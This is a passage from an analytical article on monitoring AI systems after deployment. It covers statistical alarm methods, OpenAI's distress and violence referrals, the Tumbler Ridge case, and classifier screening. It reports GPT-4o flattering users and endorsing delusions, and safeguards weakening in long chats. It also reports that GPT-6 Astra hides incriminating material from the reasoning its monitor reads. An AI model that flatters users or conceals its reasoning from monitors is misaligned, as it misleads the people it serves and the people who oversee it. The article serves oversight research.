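MaxSPRT tests whether the risk has been higher than expected over the whole period since monitoring began. That suits a vaccine, which has the same effect in its first week as in its hundredth. But a prediction model may work well for two years and then fail after a change in the hospital's software, and the earlier good results can hide the fault.

Suppose a model misses one sepsis case a week, its normal rate, for 100 weeks, and then a fault doubles the rate to two. If monitoring is planned to run until 300 misses would be expected, MaxSPRT raises an alarm only in the 35th week of the fault, when the model has missed 170 cases instead of the expected 135.

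A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) avoids this by forgetting good periods. Each week the user adds a number that is positive if there were too many misses and negative if there were few, and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero. To detect a doubling from one miss a week, the rule is

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *x* ln 2 − 1),

where *x* is the number of misses that week. A week with one miss subtracts 0.31, and a week with two adds 0.39. After 100 normal weeks the total is zero, so the fault starts with a clean slate instead of a large credit. If the alarm level is 5.7, two misses a week will trigger it in the 15th week, 20 weeks sooner than MaxSPRT.

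A CUSUM chart offers a different guarantee, however. If it runs forever, it will certainly give a false alarm, so its users control the average time between false alarms. With the alarm level set at 5.7, that average is at least 300 weeks. Lowering the level to 3.9 brings the alarm forward to the 11th week of the fault, but lowers the guaranteed average to 50 weeks. The hospital has to decide whether a warning four weeks earlier is worth perhaps one wasted investigation a year.

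Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm without needing a fixed end date. They work like a series of bets that the model is no longer performing normally. The user starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new result at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. At fair odds, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The user can therefore check the total as often as they like and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

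Wald's ratio is one such bet. In the earlier example with 11 cases against 4 expected, someone betting on a doubling would hold about 37 units and raise an alarm. Someone who split the first unit equally between increases of 1.2, 2 and 10 times would hold about 14 and have to wait. Splitting the bet protects against a bad guess but makes detection somewhat slower. After a long normal period the bettor will have lost nearly everything, so an anytime-valid test also needs regular restarts to detect faults that begin late.

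Dolin and colleagues point to related methods for hospitals that track many patient groups and measurements at once. Tracking so many produces more false alarms in total, just as having many air monitors in a building does.

### Late outcomes and treated patients

These calculations assume that outcomes are available when the user checks them. In vaccine monitoring, the number of cases among people vaccinated today isn't final until the risk period has passed. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near real-time vaccine monitoring systems, mainly in the US, and identified delays in the data as a possible obstacle to setting one up in the UK.

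Delays can also hide an increase. Suppose clinics give the same number of doses every week for 12 weeks, and researchers count illnesses for six weeks after each dose. People vaccinated recently have completed only part of their six weeks, so the total observation time equals that of nine weeks of doses with full follow-up. If the researchers calculate the expected count as if all 12 weeks of doses had full follow-up, it will be a third too high, and a 33 percent increase in risk would go unnoticed. They need to base the expected count on only the follow-up time that has passed, or wait until each group has completed its six weeks.

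For a model that predicts readmission within 90 days, the first reliable label arrives about 13 weeks after the prediction. A CUSUM chart that needs 15 weeks of faulty predictions would raise its alarm in the 28th week. Testing more often would not shorten the 13-week wait for labels. The hospital could use 30-day readmissions as an early warning and wait for the 90-day figures to confirm it.

The other main difficulty, which vaccine researchers don't face, is that a useful prediction changes what happens. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the deteriorations. Only 20 flagged patients get worse, so 80 of the 100 warnings appear wrong in the records, when only 60 were. A test that compares these records with data from before deployment would show a decline in accuracy, and the decline would look larger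 if the treatment worked better. If engineers retrained the model on the new records, it would learn that these patients are at low risk and might stop flagging them.

This affects some measurements less than others. If ten of the 900 unflagged patients deteriorate, the model has missed ten, whatever happened to the patients it flagged. A rise in that number is a better trigger for review than a fall in the share of correct warnings, although doctors also treat unflagged patients on their own judgement. The number of missed patients doesn't measure unnecessary warnings. A hospital could measure those by running the model for some patients without showing doctors the result, but this would withhold warnings that might help. Dolin and colleagues leave the analysis of cause and effect to future work, and recommend that hospitals also track treatments and patients' outcomes directly.

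### The FDA's current position

According to Dolin and colleagues, the FDA's guidelines for software that counts as a medical device stress continued evaluation in use, including statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. The agency is still gathering opinions on generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper with comments due by October 19. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) emphasises that the discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance and creates no current expectations for companies.

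The paper discusses rating each device on two scales, one for how independently it acts and one for how much damage a wrong output could do. According to the FDA's announcement (2026), the paper describes several approaches to "risk-proportionate postmarket monitoring". Monitoring may have to cover the general-purpose model underneath a device as well as the device, because another company often supplies that model and may update it after the device is on sale. Such an update would be a natural trigger for closer monitoring, if the supplier tells the device maker about it.

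Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The argument is that nobody can test every question a user might ask a conversational device. But the change would make patients' safety depend on monitoring when few makers have reported a plan for it and the best-developed statistical methods don't yet cover generative models. The Datalink could serve as a second line of defence for vaccines because it already had the records of millions of patients, agreed background rates and staff to investigate each alarm.

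## Distress, long conversations and flagged accounts in ChatGPT

OpenAI can search the conversations of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, far more people than the Vaccine Safety Datalink covers. But these records only help if someone has decided what to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and its launch checks included no test for flattery.

### The update that scored well

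The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those that covered behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the fault. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against the good results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

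The A/B test could not have settled the question, because people tend to like being flattered. Flattery raised the score that was supposed to reveal faults, so a trigger set on falling user approval would not have fired however often OpenAI checked it. The same preference had probably shaped the model during training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model for good answers, and OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

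OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that ChatGPT supported even delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI mentions no preset threshold in either of its accounts, so staff seem to have relied on their judgement. That worked quickly because the fault was obvious to many people within days. Complaints would be a much poorer guide to a change that made a few users slightly more dependent on the chatbot each month.

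OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, as other safety risks can. Testers' impressions of such problems can be enough to block it, even when the A/B results are good. The company also promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. The rule on testers' impressions is the most important change, but OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, and without some standard the next doubtful launch will depend on the same kind of argument as the last one.

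### Counting people in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Chief executive Sam Altman said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, which would put roughly 1.2 million people a week in the first group and 560,000 in the second.

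To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, checked them with outside clinicians, and looked for matching conversations in real use. It called the result an initial analysis that might change materially. It did not publish its detection method's error rates, which matter a great deal for events this rare.

Suppose that a detector finds 90 percent of the people in the first group and that OpenAI believes it wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If OpenAI is right and the true share is 0.15 percent, the detector flags 1.13 percent of users, and OpenAI can calculate the true share from that figure. But if the detector wrongly flags only 0.9 percent of everyone else, it flags 1.03 percent of users, and the same calculation gives an estimate of 0.04 percent, which is almost three quarters too low.

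A weekly figure also doesn't show how long people stay in distress. Over a year, 0.15 percent of users are affected if the same people appear every week, and nearly 8 percent if different people appear each week. In the first case, a small group would need close attention over many months. In the second, a very large group would need good short-term help.

The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT causes distress. Platformer cites a 2024 figure for young adults in the US: among those aged 18 to 25, 12.6 percent had seriously considered suicide. That figure covers thoughts over a year, while OpenAI counted explicit signs in a week of conversations, so the two aren't comparable. Vaccine researchers could calculate how many cases to expect without the vaccine, but nobody has an equivalent figure for distress among people who confide in a chatbot. In its posts of May 2026, OpenAI still describes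 such conversations as rare but gives no new estimates.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the type of distress. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones, though they reached the same verdict on an answer only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

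### Most alarms are false

A company that wants to help particular users has to identify them, which is harder than estimating how many there are. The precision of an alarm is the share of flagged people who really belong to the group it is looking for. It depends on three things: how common the group is (prevalence), what share of the group the alarm catches (sensitivity), and what share of everyone else it correctly ignores (specificity):

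precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

At a prevalence of 0.15 percent, 150 out of 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning. An alarm with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would catch 135 of them. It would also flag 1 percent of the other 99,850 users, or about 999 people. Only 12 percent of the flagged users (135 of 1,134) would be true cases. The table shows how this percentage changes with a rarer condition or higher specificity, keeping sensitivity at 90 percent.

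| Prevalence | Specificity | True cases flagged per 100,000 users | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 135 | 100 | 57% |
| 0.07% | 99% | 63 | 999 | 6% |
| 0.07% | 99.9% | 63 | 100 | 39% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a rare disease. To catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, it has to accept some false alarms.

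With 800 million weekly users, the detector in the first row would flag about 9 million people a week. At five minutes per case, OpenAI would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers for this one kind of distress. They would see seven harmless cases for every real one, and would probably become less careful as the week went on.

Whether 12 percent precision is good enough depends on what follows the alarm. If ChatGPT only shows the number of a crisis line, it is good enough, because a false alarm just irritates the user for a moment. The Army accepted many false fallout warnings for the same reason. Telling a relative or the police calls for higher precision, and a human check can help a lot. Suppose reviewers recognise 90 percent of the true cases and clear 95 percent of the others. Of the 1,134 flagged users, they would pass on about 121 true cases and 50 false ones, which raises precision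 to 71 percent. However, the two steps together would miss 19 percent of the people in danger. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make different mistakes from the software, although both have only the same ambiguous words to judge from.

OpenAI uses this kind of two-step check in a feature for adults that started in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a user can name one person for the company to alert. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small trained team reviews the case. If the team agrees that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message without any of the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour. The monitoring is continuous but covers only people who have signed up, which leaves out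 those who have nobody to name or don't want anyone to know.

### Long conversations and repeated flags

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

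The risk of receiving a harmful reply would grow over a long conversation even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply on a sensitive subject has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply is 1 percent after ten such replies and 63 percent after 1,000. If the chance per reply also rises as the conversation goes on, the heaviest users face an even greater risk. A random sample of conversations would provide little information about these users, because most conversations are short.

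Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. According to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, they also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

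If the allegation about the flags is correct, the system was recording signs of danger without alerting anyone. Responding to every flagged message would have been impossible for the reasons above, but a running total for each user is much more informative than a single flag. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, someone who sends 300 of them a week would get about three false flags, and would reach ten or more by chance in about one week in 900. A user in real trouble who sent as many messages and had 10 percent of them flagged would get about 30. An alarm set at ten flags a week would therefore separate these two kinds of user well.

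This calculation is weak because false flags come in clusters. A novelist working on a chapter about suicide could trigger 50 in an afternoon. A high total is therefore a good reason to have a person review the account before anyone acts on it.

OpenAI has since begun to carry information from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, such as when a harmless-looking question follows a conversation about hurting someone. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, which works as a stand-down rule, but does not say how long. Clinicians helped decide how long earlier signs should count.

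In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the new training improved safe responses by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains on the default model were 39 and 52 percent, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting levels, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90. The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some evidently contain errors, and a wrong note could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous until the note expires.

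In October 2026 OpenAI announced another response to signs of violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will answer more cautiously on subjects open to misuse when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI is working on applying the same limits to users it believes are under 18, even if their chats contain no such signs. Age alone would then trigger these limits, much as a possible accident is enough to justify an air monitor in a room that has never been contaminated.

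### Reminders by the clock

Lawmakers have chosen session length as a simpler measure of exposure for companion chatbots, which are built to hold personal conversations and keep users company.

| Rule | Who gets the reminder | When | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Users the company knows to be minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; this is not a human |
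| New York, AI companion law (in force since November 2025) | All users | At the start, then at least every three hours | This is not a human |
| China, draft rules of December 2025 | All users | After two hours of continuous use | Pause your use |

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear and did not commit to a fixed interval.

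A clock is cheap to run, easy to audit and doesn't require anyone to read conversations, but it measures exposure badly. All three rules count continuous use, so a teenager could talk to a companion for 11 hours a day, in four sessions of two and three-quarter hours, without passing the three-hour mark. Unlike a count of DAC-hours, the clock restarts after a break and gives every hour the same weight, whether the user is getting help with homework or talking about wanting to die.

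The reminder also goes only to the user, so it can't alert a parent or a reviewer. California and New York separately require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and that duty depends on what users write rather than how long they have been writing.

### When to tell the police

OpenAI treats threats to others differently from self-harm. Under its August 2025 rule, software would send the conversations of users who seemed to be planning violence to a small review team, which could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police at that time, out of respect for users' privacy.

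On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. She then apparently killed herself. Ten days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

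OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then found a violation serious enough for a ban but no "credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the shooter had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

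British Columbia gives a harsher account in a lawsuit it filed in September 2026. Bereziuk's *Canadian province files lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* reports the province's allegation that the review team found a credible and specific risk to others and recommended telling the police, but that the company overruled the team. No court has tested these allegations. The case centers on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

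According to OpenAI, its system flagged the account and a person reviewed it within the same month. The failure was in the threshold for referral. The rule required violence to be imminent, so it applied only when little time remained, and the shooting was about eight months away. The reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. But the rule as OpenAI described it offered only a referral or a ban, and did not provide for a later review of someone whose behavior was worrying but who was not yet an immediate threat.

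The ban also left OpenAI unable to monitor her, and it did not remove the danger. She opened a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but found the second account only after the police had released her name.

OpenAI has serious reasons for a high threshold. It told reporters that an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and that referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The rarity of attackers also supports this caution. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are preparing an attack. A process that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly reported only 1 in 100,000 other users would refer 72 attackers and 8,000 innocent people to the police every week.

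But that result doesn't justify waiting for near certainty once reviewers have examined a case. If failing to stop an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a visit would certainly stop the attack, a referral is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If a visit has only a 1 in 10 chance of stopping the attack, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. Castanet reports that police had already visited the Van Rootselaar home several times over mental health concerns, so the lower chance may be more realistic. Both thresholds are far below what most people would call a credible and imminent threat. People will disagree about the ratio, but a company that stated one could at least explain how it set its threshold.

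### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company can treat the risk as imminent. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. Global News asked when the change took effect and got no answer, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could have reviewed the account again under the new criteria before the shooting.

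OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Altman later apologized to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to DW. The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the part AI played (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

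When a company adopts a new threshold, it has to decide what to do about old cases. Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). This is one of the best uses of a continuous record, because people who fell below the old threshold may still be dangerous. Solomon said that OpenAI had agreed, but its spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

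OpenAI had earlier said only that it might notify the police, but by April 2026 its policy was firmer. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company does notify them when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, and the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The rule still requires the risk to be imminent, but OpenAI now interprets that word more broadly.

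OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about 15 a week, or one a week for every 50 million users if ChatGPT still had 800 million. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not publish figures for earlier quarters, a breakdown by country or a count of arrests, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the number is too high or too low. For comparison, governments made 28 emergency requests for users' data in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

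A case OpenAI has cited as a success shows how hard it is to judge a referral even afterwards. A Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including the share of referrals that turned out to be mistaken, which is needed to know how precise its threshold is.

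### Privacy and the view from above

Some critics object to the monitoring itself. Michael Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) argues that AI companies should be open about what they do with flagged chats, rather than be required to report users. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* reports other objections. Civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes says that mandatory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Biases in training data may also lead detectors to flag members of minority groups more often.

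Another objection concerns safety as much as privacy. People who fear that a company will pass on their thoughts may stop confiding in its chatbot, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stop. If a fifth of the users in danger kept quiet, a detector that catches 90 percent of those who speak openly would catch only 72 percent of the whole group. Lowering the referral threshold therefore risks losing some of the evidence that referrals depend on.

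Users also need to know what they are agreeing to. After OpenAI described its referral rule in 2025, heise online asked the company whether it scans all chats, including those of paying customers. It was still waiting for an answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The April 2026 post says that automated systems look for signs of concern "at scale", but not whether they check every chat.

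Barez argues that a credible threat shows only in patterns of behaviour across several sessions. Looking for such patterns is the most promising way to reduce false alarms, but it is also the most intrusive, because it means keeping and connecting more of each person's conversations.

A company can learn a good deal without having staff read individuals' chats, which partly answers the privacy objection. In December 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, described a system for this called Clio. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that contain too few users and runs a final check for private information. Analysts see the groups that remain. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already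 knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

This kind of analysis suits faults that affect many people. A company that had used it to summarise GPT-4o's answers, as well as what users asked about, might have noticed a growing group of conversations in which the model endorsed bad plans. It could also show how often long conversations turn to self-harm, which would help a company set its thresholds.

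Clio can't find a single dangerous person, because it discards small groups to protect privacy, and a lone user describing an attack would be discarded with them. A company that wants to find such a person has to be able to trace a pattern back to an account. Anthropic has done this with a network of accounts producing spam, which it removed after Clio detected the pattern, although no single conversation looked like a violation. Software also still processes every conversation, so Clio addresses the objection to humans reading conversations better than the objection to surveillance.

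## Capability thresholds: when developers begin to screen all traffic

OpenAI's alarms for distress and violence respond to what users write. Developers also screen traffic because of what a model can do, even if nobody has misused it yet. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer that checked only a weekly sample would probably find the first case too late.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set capability thresholds, and the developers test their models against them. When a model reaches a threshold, the safeguards usually include automatically screening all its conversations for the dangerous subject that the threshold covers.

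The tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better prompting or more time might reveal more. To account for this, Anthropic's policy at the time also required stronger safeguards if the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

### Two decisions without proof

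Anthropic first applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out. The company had already decided to protect its next top model early, partly to gain practice with the safeguards.

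Before Opus 4, Anthropic relied on training its models to refuse dangerous requests and on general detection of misuse. For Opus 4 it added classifiers, language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and can block an answer. At first they covered only biological weapons. Other classifiers examine traffic afterwards. These are more accurate because they can use more computing power on each conversation, but they cannot stop an answer already sent. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often the real-time classifiers miss something or block harmless work.

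Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. It was the company's first product with a "High" rating for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

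The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It was the best OpenAI model at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert. The nonprofit SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

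OpenAI chose the higher rating because its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and several small gains could together carry a model across it. This is sensible, because comparing each model with a fixed standard catches gradual change that a comparison with the previous model can miss. If a developer only reacted when a model scored ten points higher than the last one, four successive gains of five points would never trigger a response, although they total 20.

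Because of the rating, OpenAI automatically screened all the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools, and had people review suspicious accounts. OpenAI gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, a model in its next main release.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began treating models as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. The next level, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

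On August 7, 2026, after testing its upcoming model Astra for a few days, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

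OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating 25 days later. Astra scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system. This evidence is far stronger than what either company had in 2025, and most of the new controls were in place or under way before OpenAI had finished collecting it.

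OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the closer monitoring to both Astra's ability and the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the monitoring would have changed without the break-in.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it added a monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. OpenAI applies it to all use of Astra with tools, at a "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

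OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the limits of this monitor. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may happen before it intervenes. Some requests from other companies' software can't be linked to each other, so the monitor can flag one of them but can't reconstruct or pause the whole task. Astra is also better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which is part of what the monitor reads.

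### Screening in two stages

Running a capable model on every conversation is expensive, so developers screen everything with a cheap classifier and pass a small share to a stronger one. People do the second check for ChatGPT's trusted contacts, but they could not do it at this volume or in the seconds before a user expects an answer.

If the cheap classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the stronger one costs *c*₂, and the cheap one passes on a share *f*, the average cost is

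*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a first classifier read all traffic and passed about 10 percent of it to a stronger one. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger one, so the system's average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the stronger classifier would need to read everything. The first classifier accounts for 77 percent of this, so making it more efficient saves the most.

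Cunningham and colleagues did this with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The model already computes that activity when it writes an answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The table compares their systems. A "serious weakness" is a method that paid testers used to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Cost relative to the original | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
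|---|---|---|
| Original design, separate checks on questions and answers | 1 | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, with a cheap classifier first | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The cost figures are convincing, but the last column is based on very few cases. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts. If it were only as secure as the original, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The final system is probably more secure than the original, but the size of the improvement is still unknown.

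Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that screening adds about 1 percent to computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the first generation. The share of harmless requests refused fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. If each conversation counted as one request, the hypothetical assistant with 10 million conversations a week would interrupt about 5,000 harmless ones instead of 38,000.

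Lower screening costs make it easier for developers to act on a mere possibility of danger. Suppose a developer screens traffic only when the expected benefit exceeds the computing cost. If that cost falls from 23.7 to 1 percent, screening is worthwhile at a probability of danger about 24 times lower. Screening whenever a developer "cannot rule out" danger was therefore much more expensive in early 2025 than it is now.

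Two stages can also miss more than a single stage would, because the stronger model checks only what the first classifier flags. In ChatGPT agent, the first classifier only decides whether a message is about biology. OpenAI reported that its recall, or sensitivity, was 96 percent for biology-related content in a sample resembling real traffic. About a quarter of what it flagged had nothing to do with biology, but this did little harm because the flagged content was only sent for a second check.

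The stronger model then classified the content as dangerous or not. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 84 percent of the dangerous cases, and 65 percent of the cases it flagged were dangerous. If the two recall figures applied to the same traffic and the errors were independent, the whole system would catch about 80 percent of dangerous cases (0.96 × 0.84). Its performance on ordinary traffic is unknown. Recall may be higher there because the test set included examples that an earlier version had misclassified, but precision is probably lower because dangerous requests are much rarer.

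The model's own refusals are another layer. ChatGPT agent gave safe answers to 88 percent of the hardest prompts written by testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. A user who finds a way past one layer may be able to adapt it to the next, so the share that gets past both could be higher than the roughly 2 percent found by multiplying the remaining 12 percent by the monitor's 20 percent miss rate.

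For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI has added a probe-like check that holds back an answer while another model examines it. If that model finds nothing harmful, the answer continues, so a false alarm causes a short delay instead of a refusal.

### Harm spread over many messages

A screen that judges each message separately can miss harm spread over many messages, none of which looks dangerous alone. OpenAI expects that someone would have to use a model persistently for weeks or months to cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic's advisers likewise described a long process with repeated interactions. For cybersecurity, OpenAI assesses risk over a whole campaign, which may involve several sessions and accounts.

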